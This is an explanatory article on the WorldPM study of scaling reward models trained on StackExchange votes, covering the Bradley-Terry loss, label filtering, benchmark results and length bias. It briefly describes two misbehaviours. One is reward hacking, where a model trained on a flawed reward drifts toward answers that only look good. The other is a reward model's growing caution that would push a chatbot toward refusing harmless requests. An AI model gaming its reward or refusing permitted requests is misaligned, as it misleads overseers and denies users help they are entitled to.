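# WorldPM: Alibaba Qwen's study of how human preference models scale

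## How forum votes are turned into a reward model

WorldPM, short for World Preference Modeling, studies how well language models can learn human preferences from votes on internet forums, and how that ability grows with more data and larger models. Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University published the study in May 2025. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Users' votes determined which answer in each pair was treated as better. With more training, the models became steadily better at catching flaws planted in answers, and the larger ones also improved at telling correct answers from wrong ones. More data did not steadily improve the models' results on tests of taste.

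### What a reward model computes

A reward model is a language model that scores an answer by how much people would prefer it. Engineers build one by taking an ordinary language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the reward model on preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two answers, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A second language model then writes answers to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. Training adjusts the second model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from where it began. The reward model replaces human judges, who could not read so many answers. Its mistakes carry over to the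 second model. For example, if the reward model overrates answers that merely look good, the second model drifts towards those, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Wang and colleagues use the standard one, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

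P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the gap between the scores counts. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A pulls ahead. The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the chosen answer:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Training adjusts the model to lower the average of this quantity. The test loss is the same average on pairs the model did not train on, and lower is better.

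The model card for *WorldPM-72B*, the largest model in the study, gives an example in which the prompt asks for tips for better sleep. One reply lists three sensible habits and scores 0.63. The other suggests pills or watching television until tired and scores −1.64. The gap is 2.27, so the formula gives the first reply a 91% chance of being the one people prefer. If people do prefer it, the loss is about 0.10. A model that guessed by giving both replies the same score would have a loss of 0.69. If the label had wrongly favoured the second reply, the loss would have been 2.37, because a wrong label produces a large loss when the model strongly favours the better reply.

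### Scaling laws and a forerunner

Wang and colleagues took their question from work on ordinary language models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's test loss falls as a power law when its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it grows. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) gives the usual form, L = β·X^α, where L is the loss, X is whichever quantity is growing, and α is a negative number. Each tenfold increase in X therefore cuts the loss by the same percentage, about 11% if α is −0.05. Developers can use such laws to forecast the results of a large training run from small ones. The 2025 paper also found that a power law in computing power closely fits the loss of reward models that learn to tell the outputs of different language models apart, which is a different task from predicting human votes.

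The obstacle for human preferences was a shortage of data, because paying people to compare answers is expensive and purpose-made datasets are small by the standards of language-model training. Forums offer a way around this, since their users have been rating answers for years without pay. The AI company Anthropic tried the idea first, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which added a stage between ordinary language training and the final training on a small set of human comparisons. In that stage, models learned from 5.8 million StackExchange pairs, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 1.4 million Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. The extra stage helped most when the final dataset was tiny. With 500 pairs, it clearly improved models above about a billion parameters but did little for smaller ones.

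Wang and colleagues write that this earlier work did not explore how forum training itself scales, which is nearly right. In an appendix, Askell and colleagues did plot the loss on unseen forum and Wikipedia pairs against model size. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, departed from the trend for reasons they could not identify. But they were interested in how forum training benefits later training. They did not track how a forum-trained model's results on outside tests changed as its data grew, which is the core of WorldPM.

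The two recipes also differ. Askell and colleagues found that forum training on the preference loss alone transferred poorly, and was typically worse than skipping the stage. It worked once they added a second loss that trained the model to imitate the better text in each pair. They guessed that the preference loss alone lets a model rely on trivial cues such as length. They also got better transfer by recasting each comparison as two separate good-or-bad judgements, one for each text. Wang and colleagues say they follow this "binary" approach, but the pairs they describe compare two answers directly, which Askell and colleagues call the ranked form, and the only loss they describe is the Bradley-Terry loss. It is unclear why the simpler recipe worked for Wang and colleagues. Their models started from much stronger language models and saw more pairs, but they ran no test to separate these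 possible causes.

### From votes to pairs

On StackExchange, users can vote an answer up or down, and the person who asked the question can mark an answer as accepted. Wang and colleagues count an acceptance as one more upvote and subtract the downvotes to give each answer a net score. For each question, they randomly draw two answers with different scores and treat the higher-scoring one as the chosen answer. This excludes questions that have only one answer or whose answers all have the same score. Much of the data is lost this way, since most questions on the site have only one reply and many replies have no votes.

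One WorldPM training example comes from the mathematics board. A user asks whether every continuous function from the rational numbers to the rational numbers extends to a continuous function on the real numbers. The chosen answer, with 16 upvotes, says no and gives as a counterexample a function equal to 0 where x² is below 2 and to 1 where x² is above 2. The rejected answer, with 6 upvotes, states a condition under which the extension does exist. Because both answers contain real mathematics, a model has to identify which one better answers the question to predict the vote, a harder training task than comparing a good answer with a useless one.

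Askell and colleagues had used a coarser scale. They took the base-2 logarithm of one plus the upvotes, rounded it to a whole number, and added one point for acceptance. Answers with 16 and 14 upvotes would tie under that rule but form a pair under the WorldPM rule. Acceptance also counted for more in the older scheme, where it added about as much to the score as doubling the votes.

To check whether a gap of one or two votes is informative, Wang and colleagues trained separately on pairs with vote gaps of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and 11 or more. Accuracy was similar across the groups, and they concluded that the margin does not matter. This holds on most of their benchmarks, with some variation. On RewardBench, a widely used test collection, the closest pairs gave 79.9% accuracy and the other groups 84% to 86%. On RM-Bench, a similar collection, accuracy fell from 75.2% for the closest pairs to 71.1%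 for the widest. Since neither close nor wide gaps gave better accuracy overall, keeping the close pairs adds a great deal of data with little loss of accuracy. Answers posted early also have longer to collect votes, an advantage that this test does not address and that pairs built on net votes alone do not correct for.

The choice of forum mattered far more than the margin. The team collected 800,000 pairs each from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, and trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B separately on each set. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model scored the better answer higher; chance is 50%. The first two rows come from the PPE benchmark. One uses votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots, and the other uses answers checked against known solutions. RMB relies mainly on labels from the language model GPT-4. The last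 two test sets mix chat, coding, mathematics and safety. ArmoRM, an existing open reward model with 8 billion parameters, is included for comparison.

| Test | Quora | Reddit | StackExchange | StackExchange, mathematics board only | ArmoRM (reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, Arena votes | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| PPE, checked answers | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
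| RewardBench | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 75.4 |

StackExchange beat both other forums on all five tests. It also beat ArmoRM on two of them, although none of its text came from chatbot conversations. The team therefore used only StackExchange for the full study.

Surprisingly, a model trained only on votes from the mathematics board predicted the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors as well as a model trained on the whole StackExchange network. Separate runs on the programming board and on the 170 or so smaller boards also gave similar results to each other. Wang and colleagues infer that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. Their results support a slightly narrower claim, that StackExchange voters reward the same things on every board and that these overlap with what scores well on the benchmarks. Part of that overlap could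 be superficial, since longer answers on the site tend to get more votes.

### Training settings

Wang and colleagues gathered as many StackExchange questions, answers and votes as they could, which gave them about 15 million pairs, or roughly 30 billion tokens. They describe this as modest next to the trillions of tokens used to train an ordinary language model. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters in a single pass over the pairs, with 1,536 updates of 10,000 pairs each. The models read at most 2,048 tokens at a time.

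The team trained every model size with the same settings, including a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.000003. This keeps the comparison between sizes simple, but the settings may suit one size better than another. The team tested alternatives only on the 7-billion-parameter model, where learning rates from a third to about three times the final value made little difference.

The Qwen team tried batches of 2,500 to 40,000 pairs, and larger batches did better. They took this as a sign that learning preferences is hard and benefits from a more accurate estimate of the loss at each step. But every run had 256 updates, so the runs with the largest batches also saw sixteen times as many pairs as the runs with the smallest, and some of the gain may come from the extra data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later project by the company Skywork AI, used the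 WorldPM settings for its final runs and found that a batch of about 10,000 reduced compute by about 35% without changing final accuracy.

### Are the disputed votes noise?

Early in the project, Wang and colleagues assumed that forum votes contained many errors and put considerable effort into cleaning them. Their main method was to score every pair with an existing reward model and discard the pairs in which that model preferred the answer with fewer votes. When they filtered with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model, the effect depended on the forum. Quora's scores rose from 69.0% to 85.4% on RewardBench and from 66.1% to 76.1% on RMB. StackExchange's scores rose from 84.4% to 84.9% on RewardBench and fell from 76.7% to 76.3% on RMB. The largest gain for StackExchange on any of the five tests was two points, on the checked answers.

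A second experiment used 2 million StackExchange pairs and two filters, the Qwen model and Athene-70B, another strong reward model. On most tests, filtering with either or both raised accuracy by at most about two points. The resulting models scored about 65% on the checked answers, while the filters themselves scored more than 70%. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains to StackExchange's stricter moderation, which left little bad data to remove.

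The researchers then examined the pairs that the Qwen filter had discarded. They grouped the pairs by score gap, which is the filter's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each group. A negative gap means that the filter scored the rejected answer higher than the one voters preferred.

| Gap according to the filter | PPE, Arena votes | PPE, checked answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
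|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 to 10 (kept) | 62.8 | 64.6 | 76.6 | 85.4 | 75.2 |
| 0 to 0.7 (kept) | 62.9 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 84.5 | 74.0 |
| −1.6 to 0 (discarded) | 38.1 | 36.0 | 24.9 | 20.3 | 23.7 |
| −10 to −1.6 (discarded) | 37.3 | 35.0 | 23.0 | 15.8 | 24.6 |

Models trained on the discarded labels scored far below the 50% or so expected if those labels had no relation to the quality of the answers. Reversing these models' predictions, which turns 20.3% into 79.7%, makes them perform nearly as well as models trained on the pairs that the filter kept.

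Wang and colleagues conclude that the discarded pairs are not noise. They argue that filtering makes the new model reproduce the filter's biases, and that researchers should treat apparent contradictions in the votes as real human preferences and let a large model learn the patterns behind them. Qwen adds on the model card that forum votes have an underlying logic because they come from real people, even if no single person could explain it, and that a model can keep improving as long as its training signal is reasonable and challenging.

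The same table can also be read the opposite way. If a reward model learns the right preference from a pair only after its labels are swapped, the original label was probably wrong. Five of the WorldPM authors, including first author Binghai Wang, had taken this view in January 2024. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of chatbot conversations and averaged the models' predictions for each pair. The average contradicted the human label for about a quarter of the pairs. A reward model trained on the most strongly contradicted pairs did worse than chance, and swapping the labels on those pairs fixed the problem. The 2024 report calls these pairs "incorrect" and notes that human labellers often disagree. Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

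Other papers have built on this reading. *RLTHF* (2025) swapped the labels that a reward model disputed (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries). Language models trained on the altered data improved more than those trained on the original. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates how likely each pair's label is to be reversed, based partly on the model's own confidence about the two answers.

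These swapping experiments can't distinguish between the two readings, because the filter itself produces the pattern. Even if every vote were a coin toss, the pairs discarded for contradicting a reward model would have labels exactly opposite to that model's rankings. A new model trained on those pairs would learn the reversed rankings. Since the Qwen filter scores between 64% and 92% on the five benchmarks, the new model would score well below 50%, as it did. The same would happen if every vote were sincere and well informed. A gain from swapping labels means that the reward model agrees with the benchmark more often than the labellers did, which doesn't establish that the labellers were mistaken.

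Fresh human judgement is a better guide. Liu and colleagues had people re-examine pairs whose labels a reward model contradicted. The reviewers agreed with two ordinary reward models in 57% and 61% of cases, and with a pair of reward models that the team had trained under close human guidance in 92%. A label that an ordinary reward model contradicts is therefore wrong somewhat more often than not. Both camps are partly right, and Wang and colleagues had good reason to distrust their filter. These figures apply only loosely to StackExchange, because over 99% of the Skywork data contains text written by language models.

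How much this matters depends on whether the errors are random or consistent. Random errors largely cancel out over many pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a controlled test in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 labels. In some runs chance decided the close calls, and one scaling formula fitted well across different levels of this noise. Consistent errors do not cancel out, and a model trained on more data only learns them better.

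The Skywork project, published in July 2025, challenges the idea of scaling by simply accumulating more data. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after curation. Human annotators checked a small share using search engines and other tools, language models labelled more using the human decisions as examples, and reward models filtered the rest. In an experiment on an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding curated pairs kept helping. Over eight rounds of curation, average benchmark accuracy rose from 72.2% with the original data to 79.0% with filtered data, and to 83.0% when the team also swapped the labels of rejected pairs and put them back. Human annotation was essential, since a version that used only language models and a reward model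 reached only about 74%. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to overtake the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The result conflicts with WorldPM less than it seems to. The Skywork pool mixes labels from dozens of sources that followed different standards, whereas StackExchange is one network with fairly consistent voters and strict moderation. Liu and colleagues trained nothing larger than 9 billion parameters, and they tracked an average over many benchmarks, which can hide progress on correctness when there is none on taste. For that last reason, they describe their finding as partly in line with WorldPM. They also caution that not every pair they discarded was wrong, and that their strict guidelines may have removed minority preferences, which Wang and colleagues wanted to keep. A direct test would compare curated and uncurated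 StackExchange votes at full scale. The WorldPM filtering tests stopped at 2 million pairs and a 7-billion-parameter model, so they leave open whether cleaner votes would have improved the 72-billion-parameter model.

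## Which judgements improve with more data and larger models

To find out what the models had learned beyond predicting forum votes, Wang and colleagues tested them on 12 sets of answer pairs from outside StackExchange. Three are adversarial tests, in which the worse answer reads well but has a planted flaw. Six are objective tests, in which one answer is correct and the other wrong. Three are subjective tests, in which the label is somebody's opinion of which answer is better. They measured the Bradley-Terry loss on each set as the training data grew, for models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters (1.5B, 7B and 72B).

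### The twelve tests

The adversarial group consists of three sets. The chat part of RM-Bench includes answers with deliberately inserted factual errors. OffsetBias pairs good answers with polished ones that contain mistakes or stray from the question. LLMBar, the main source of RewardBench's hard chat questions, uses subtly flawed answers designed to mislead a judge. In an invented example, two replies explain why summers are warm. One plainly describes the tilt of the Earth's axis, while the other wrongly says, in smoother prose, that the Earth moves closer to the sun.

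The objective group covers programming (MBPP-Plus and HumanEvalPack), mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA) and following precise instructions such as a word limit (IFEval). In a typical mathematics pair, two solutions might use the same method until one makes an arithmetic error and gets the wrong answer. Four of the six sets come from *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE), for which Frick, Li and colleagues collected 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts and labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. Wang and colleagues removed Claude 3 Haiku's answers from MBPP-Plus because its shorter programs were so often the correct ones that a reward model could have passed the test by favouring short answers.

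The subjective labels come from three kinds of judge. Chatbot Arena visitors voted on the 16,038 pairs in PPE without strict rules. Trained annotators labelled HelpSteer2, following guidelines and checking their work against one another. GPT-4 labelled the helpfulness part of RMB, with some human verification. In one Chatbot Arena pair, a visitor asked for a concise script that copies the text of the link under the mouse pointer. The visitor chose a script of a few lines that cannot work, because it looks for the link under a name that does not exist. WorldPM preferred the rejected script, which was much longer and correct, scoring it 1.42 and the visitor's choice −0.66.

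### Three patterns, and a fourth for safety

The table shows how the test loss changed as the models trained on more pairs.

| Group | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 tests) | Falls on all | Falls on all | Falls on all |
| Objective (6 tests) | Improves on none | Falls weakly on MBPP-Plus and IFEval, rises on harder tests such as HumanEvalPack and GPQA | Falls on all |
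| Subjective (3 tests) | Flat or rising | Flat or rising | Flat or rising |

WorldPM's accuracy reached about 90% on two adversarial tests, OffsetBias and the RM-Bench chat pairs. This matters for reward hacking because Wang and colleagues suggest that the weakness behind reward hacking may come from too little training data. Some gains of this kind may not need human votes. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* describes reward models trained on the beginnings and endings of web documents, with no human labels. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical text brought steady gains on RewardBench, whereas WorldPM used 30 billion tokens of forum data.

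On the objective tests, whether more data helped depended on model size. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that performance rose with size, at least on a mixed benchmark. It trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, all from the Qwen2.5 family.

Results on the subjective tests levelled off at around 3 million pairs, a fifth of the data. The 7B and 72B models did about equally well, while the 1.5B model differed clearly from both. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can predict particular users' preferences, found something similar in an unrelated family of models. The 7B InternLM2 reward model scored between 66% and 75% in the benchmark's three domains. The 1.8B version scored much lower, at 49% to 59%, but the 20B version also scored lower, at 63% to 67%.

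*Beyond Correctness* (2025) isolated taste more fully by using pairs of written pieces chosen so that objective differences in quality would not reveal which one was preferred. Reward models that output a single score, as WorldPM does, were right 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and models with 27 billion parameters did worse than those with 7 billion. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning before judging were right 81.8% of the time. Taste is therefore at least partly predictable, and the stagnation may be due more to how these models are built and trained than to taste itself.

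Safety judgements follow none of the three patterns. On RewardBench's safety questions, the loss of the 1.5B model kept falling, while the losses of the larger two levelled off, with accuracy above 90%. On the harmlessness part of RMB, the loss fell for the 1.5B model, levelled off for the 7B model and rose for the 72B model, the reverse of the objective results. RM-Bench helps explain this because it separates harmful requests from those that only look harmful, such as a question about weapons in a video game. The loss fell and then held steady on the harmful requests, but rose late in training on the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as growing caution, and suggest that the caution may be justified, since knowledge about a weapon in a game might carry over to a real one. Still, RLHF with such a reward model would push a chatbot towards refusing innocent requests.

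### The sudden drop at 12.6 million pairs

The training loss of the 72B model fell gradually for most of the run, then dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs, or roughly update 1,260 of 1,536. At the same moment the gradient, which measures how strongly a batch of data pushes on the model's parameters, spiked and then quickly settled. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany". They interpret this as the model finding a steep path to a better solution and learning a more general representation of human preferences.

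One run is not enough to confirm that. Unusual data or a numerical fault can also make the gradient spike. Because the model saw each pair only once, a shift towards easier pairs late in the run would lower the training loss even if the model had not improved. Repeating the run with the pairs in a different order would help, since a drop caused by particular pairs would move with them. The researchers do not describe such a repeat or report a jump in test results at that point.

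One result in the paper is mild evidence against the epiphany. When WorldPM picked the best of 256 chatbot answers, scores on Arena Hard, a benchmark judged by a language model, stopped improving at about 10 million training pairs, before the drop. But Arena Hard measures opinion, so it could miss a gain in correctness.

### Explaining the subjective results

Wang and colleagues argue that a subjective label mixes many qualities. Someone comparing two answers may consider usefulness, relevance and brevity, and people weigh these differently. Qwen's model card describes the test result as an average over these dimensions, so it can stay flat if the model improves on some and gets worse on others. Length is the main example. WorldPM's preference for long answers weakens as the model grows, while some judges still like them. The researchers also blame inconsistent labels, since two people with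 the same standard can disagree about which answer meets it.

Some labels are wrong. A Chatbot Arena visitor asked two chatbots to prove or disprove that, for all integers, if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. One chatbot answered that the statement is true and gave a muddled argument about absolute values. The other gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The visitor voted for the false proof. WorldPM scored the false proof −1.84 and the correct answer 0.76, which implies a 7% chance of the visitor's choice. Its loss on the pair was therefore 2.67, almost four times the loss from giving each answer a 50% chance.

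If mistakes like this are random, they cannot flatten a curve by themselves. Suppose a fifth of the labels in a test are reversed at random. A model whose agreement with the true preferences rises from 70% to 80% would then go from 62% to 68% on the faulty labels, a smaller but still visible gain. Disagreement between people is also a poor explanation for the RMB result, because GPT-4 supplied most of RMB's labels.

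The models had also not reached the highest score possible with these labels. After training on 2 million pairs, the 7B model agreed with 63.1% of the Arena votes and 75.6% of the RMB labels. Athene-70B, one of the reward models the team had used as a filter, agreed with 66.4% and 80.7%. More forum data did not close that gap, even at 72 billion parameters.

A consistent conflict between StackExchange voters and other judges fits the results better. HelpSteer2 offers some direct evidence, because its annotators rated five qualities separately. As training went on, WorldPM's loss rose on the ratings for verbosity and complexity, both of which tend to increase with length. The averaging account predicts this kind of decline. It also predicts an improvement elsewhere, most obviously in correctness, but the evidence for that is weaker. The correctness ratings closely tracked those for helpfulness,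 and Wang and colleagues do not report a separate gain on them. Annotators may have given helpful answers high marks for correctness without checking them closely, which would hide any gain.

### When loss rises but the ranking stays the same

Part of the pattern may come from the choice of measure. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, while the Bradley-Terry loss also depends on how far apart the scores are. In a simplified case, every pair has the same score gap g, and the labels agree with the model in a fraction a of the pairs. The average loss is then

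loss = ln(1 + exp(−g)) + (1 − a) · g

If the labels agree with the model 65% of the time, widening every score gap from 1 to 2 raises the loss from 0.66 to 0.83, although the model ranks every pair as before. At 90% agreement, the same change lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.33. At about 81% agreement, it leaves the loss unchanged.

Training on the Bradley-Terry loss rewards a model for widening the gap between the two responses' scores in pairs that it ranks correctly, so WorldPM's gaps probably grew during training. Wider gaps alone would lower the loss on tests that the model mostly gets right, such as OffsetBias, and raise it on tests where the model agrees with fewer than two thirds of the labels, such as the Arena votes. They could also explain why the 7B model seemed to get worse at GPQA. Even after fine-tuning on purpose-made preference data, the study's 7B reward models ranked only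 55% to 58% of the GPQA pairs correctly, an accuracy that justifies only very small gaps.

The reported accuracies only partly support this. The 7B model's accuracy on Arena votes was 62.8% in a run on 800,000 pairs and 63.1% in a run on 2 million, so its ranking of the answers had not got worse. On several safety tests, however, accuracy fell late in training, which means the rankings did get worse and wider gaps cannot be the full explanation.

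The study's analysis of style provides a better check. Wang and colleagues multiplied the models' scores by whatever constant gave the lowest loss, which cancels any uniform widening of the gaps between scores. With length and formatting also taken into account, the 72B model beat the 7B model overall, though not on the GPT-4 labels. More training data still brought no improvement, and the researchers leave the reason as an open question. Overconfidence can therefore explain why the loss on subjective judgements rises, but not why more data doesn't reduce it.

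### How well the term "scaling law" fits

In research on language models, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to quantities such as its number of parameters or the amount of training data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues found as −0.076 for parameters and −0.095 for data. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 16%, and a tenfold increase in data cuts it by about 20%. According to the same work, the law became influential because it holds over many orders of magnitude.

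WorldPM does not yet let researchers forecast the results of large training runs from small ones. Wang and colleagues describe the falling test losses as power laws but give no fitted exponents in their text, so readers cannot work out how much ten times as many votes would lower the loss. They describe the training loss as falling logarithmically, which is a different curve, because each tenfold increase in data subtracts a fixed amount from the loss instead of a fixed percentage. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) trained 117 models with different combinations of model size and data, and checked that the losses formed nearly straight lines on logarithmic axes, as a power law requires, before fitting a formula. WorldPM provides good evidence of a trend on the adversarial tests, but its results are not precise enough to call that trend a law.

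The researchers call the objective results "emergence", a term that has a similar problem. It refers to abilities that small models lack and large ones have, and it usually suggests an abrupt change. The study tested only three sizes, with none between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so its results cannot distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one. The 7B model's weak gains on two tests look more like a gradual change. The loss can also exaggerate the contrast between models, because wider score gaps lower the loss only once accuracy is high enough. A modest difference in accuracy between two models could then send their losses in opposite directions.

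Even with many more measurements, it can be hard to identify the shape of a curve. For *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, researchers trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to a prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter model that had supplied the training labels scored the winners. With M comparisons, the largest gain over an average answer followed

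peak gain ≈ a + b · √(log M)

where a and b are fitted constants. The researchers derived this form from a simple model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve and comparisons help to find the best of them. Returns diminish quickly. On the fitted curve, going from 600 comparisons to 10,000 brings as much as going from 10,000 to about 280,000.

For the smallest reward model, the square-root formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation, and a plain logarithm accounted for 99.0%. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, the plain logarithm fitted slightly better. The square-root formula's advantage was clearer for the larger models.

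This formula describes how good an answer one can find using the reward model, while WorldPM's power laws describe how well a model predicts the labels on a fixed set of pairs, so it neither confirms nor contradicts them. The experiment also used scores from a single judge, itself a reward model, both to label the training data and to measure success. It therefore could not reproduce the conflict between one group's votes and another's tastes that probably limits WorldPM's performance on the subjective tests.

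## How reliance on length and formatting changes

People and AI judges often favour answers that are longer or that use lists, headers and bold text, and a reward model can learn this preference as a shortcut. Wang and colleagues attribute WorldPM's flat results on subjective tests partly to style, because its preference for long answers weakened while some judges still favoured them.

### Why style is a tempting shortcut

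On a forum, length is a reasonable clue to quality because a longer reply usually took more effort, but it misleads when the extra length is padding. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that each exaggerated one feature, for example by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list, and then tested reward models and AI judges on the pairs. The models preferred the list in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. People mostly agreed with the reward models about lists, but disagreed more than half the time about jargon and vagueness.

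The reward models could have learned such tendencies from their training data. In a sample of that data, annotators chose the answer in list form 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was a list.

AI judges tend to favour longer answers even when people rate the answers as equally good. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, when people rated a comparison as a tie but an AI judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The preference varied among the five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026). Three clearly favoured answers padded with filler, while Claude slightly preferred the versions without it.

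### How style control works

Wang and colleagues adapted a method from the team behind Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. It measures four features of each answer: its length in tokens, and its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. For each feature, the style difference between answers A and B is

Z = normalise((feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B))

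where "normalise" puts the four features on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Before normalising, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

LMSYS used these differences to correct the rankings of chatbots. Wang and colleagues used them to correct the test results of reward models. If D is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the combined score is

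R = αD + βZ

Here α is a single weight and β is a set of four weights, one for each style feature. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns R into a probability that A wins. The researchers chose the weights that minimise the average loss on the judges' labels. They call this linear regression, but fitting a probability by minimising log loss is logistic regression, as LMSYS calls it.

In a hypothetical example, a reward model scores answer A 0.3 below answer B, so D is −0.3. A is three times as long as B, so Z for length is 0.5 before normalising. With α at 1 and no style term, A has a 43% chance of winning. If the judges like long answers and the fitted weight for length is 0.8, R becomes −0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, and A's chance rises to 52%.

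Style control of this kind therefore adds the judges' taste in style to the reward model's score. AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark with an AI judge, instead removes the judge's taste for length from the result. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much length affects the judge, then calculates what the result would be if both answers were equally long. Adding the style term still allows a fair comparison between reward models, because each gets the style weights that help it most with a given set of judges.

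The extra term is fitted to the same labels used for the test, so it cannot raise the loss. The size of the gap between the controlled and uncontrolled loss indicates how far the reward model's use of style differs from the judges'. Some of that gap may reflect real quality. LMSYS warns that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and a regression on existing votes cannot separate the two effects.

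### What style control changed in the tests

Style control had a large effect on WorldPM's loss on the Chatbot Arena votes and the GPT-4 labels, but little effect on HelpSteer2, which trained annotators labelled. On the first two tests, the effect grew with more training and larger models, as one would expect if WorldPM was moving away from the style favoured in those votes and labels. On the objective and adversarial tests, the effect stayed the same or shrank.

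Length accounted for most of the effect. Controlling for formatting alone changed the subjective results less than controlling for length alone. LMSYS had found the same in Chatbot Arena votes, where length had a weight of 0.249 and the three formatting features had weights between 0.019 and 0.031.

More training data brought no improvement even after the correction, so style explains only part of the subjective results. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the other judges also differ in ways the four features don't measure.

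Style can also distort objective tests, as it did with Claude 3 Haiku's programs in MBPP-Plus. Results on that test were unusually volatile, so the researchers checked whether a program's length relative to its pair was correlated with its correctness. The correlation was −0.62 for Claude 3 Haiku's programs, but only between −0.13 and 0.05 for those from the other three chatbots. If the longer program comes first as often as second, −0.62 means that the shorter program was correct in about 81% of pairs. Removing Claude 3 Haiku's programs was safer than correcting for style, because the correction's fitted weights could have relied on the same pattern.

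### Measuring reliance on style

To track how much WorldPM used style during training, Wang and colleagues calculated the phi coefficient, a measure of correlation between two yes-or-no variables. One variable records whether the model gives the first answer of a pair the higher score. The other records whether the first answer is longer, or in a separate calculation whether it has more formatting. The coefficient is

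φ = (n₁₁ · n₀₀ − n₁₀ · n₀₁) / √(n₁• · n₀• · n•₁ · n•₀)

In the calculation for length, n₁₁ and n₀₀ count the pairs in which the model picks the longer answer, in first and second position respectively. n₁₀ and n₀₁ count the pairs in which it picks the shorter one. The terms with dots are the row and column totals. A value of 0 means the model's choice is unrelated to length, and 1 means it always picks the longer answer.

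In a hypothetical set of 200 pairs, the longer answer comes first in 100 and second in 100. If a model picks the longer answer 70 times in each group, phi is (70 · 70 − 30 · 30) / 10,000 = 0.40. If it picks the longer answer 60 times in each group, phi is 0.20.

On held-out StackExchange pairs, the votes correlated positively with both length and formatting, and more strongly with length. The models' predictions at first correlated with both more strongly than the votes did. These correlations tended to decline with more data and larger models but stayed higher than those of the votes.

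The researchers conclude that the models over-relied on style, especially early on. The decline supports their account of the trend, but the comparison with the votes is weaker evidence of over-reliance, because phi reflects only which answer wins, not how confident the model is. Suppose voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time and nothing else in the pairs helps predict their choice. An ideal model would give the longer answer a 60% chance in every pair, so it would rank that answer first every time. Its phi would be 1.00, compared with 0.20 for the voters, even though it didn't exaggerate how much length matters.

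### Learning the exceptions

The researchers also split the validation pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. WorldPM's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer had won was about 82% very early in training and stayed roughly stable. Its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer had won started at 57% and rose slowly, by a similar amount each time the training data doubled.

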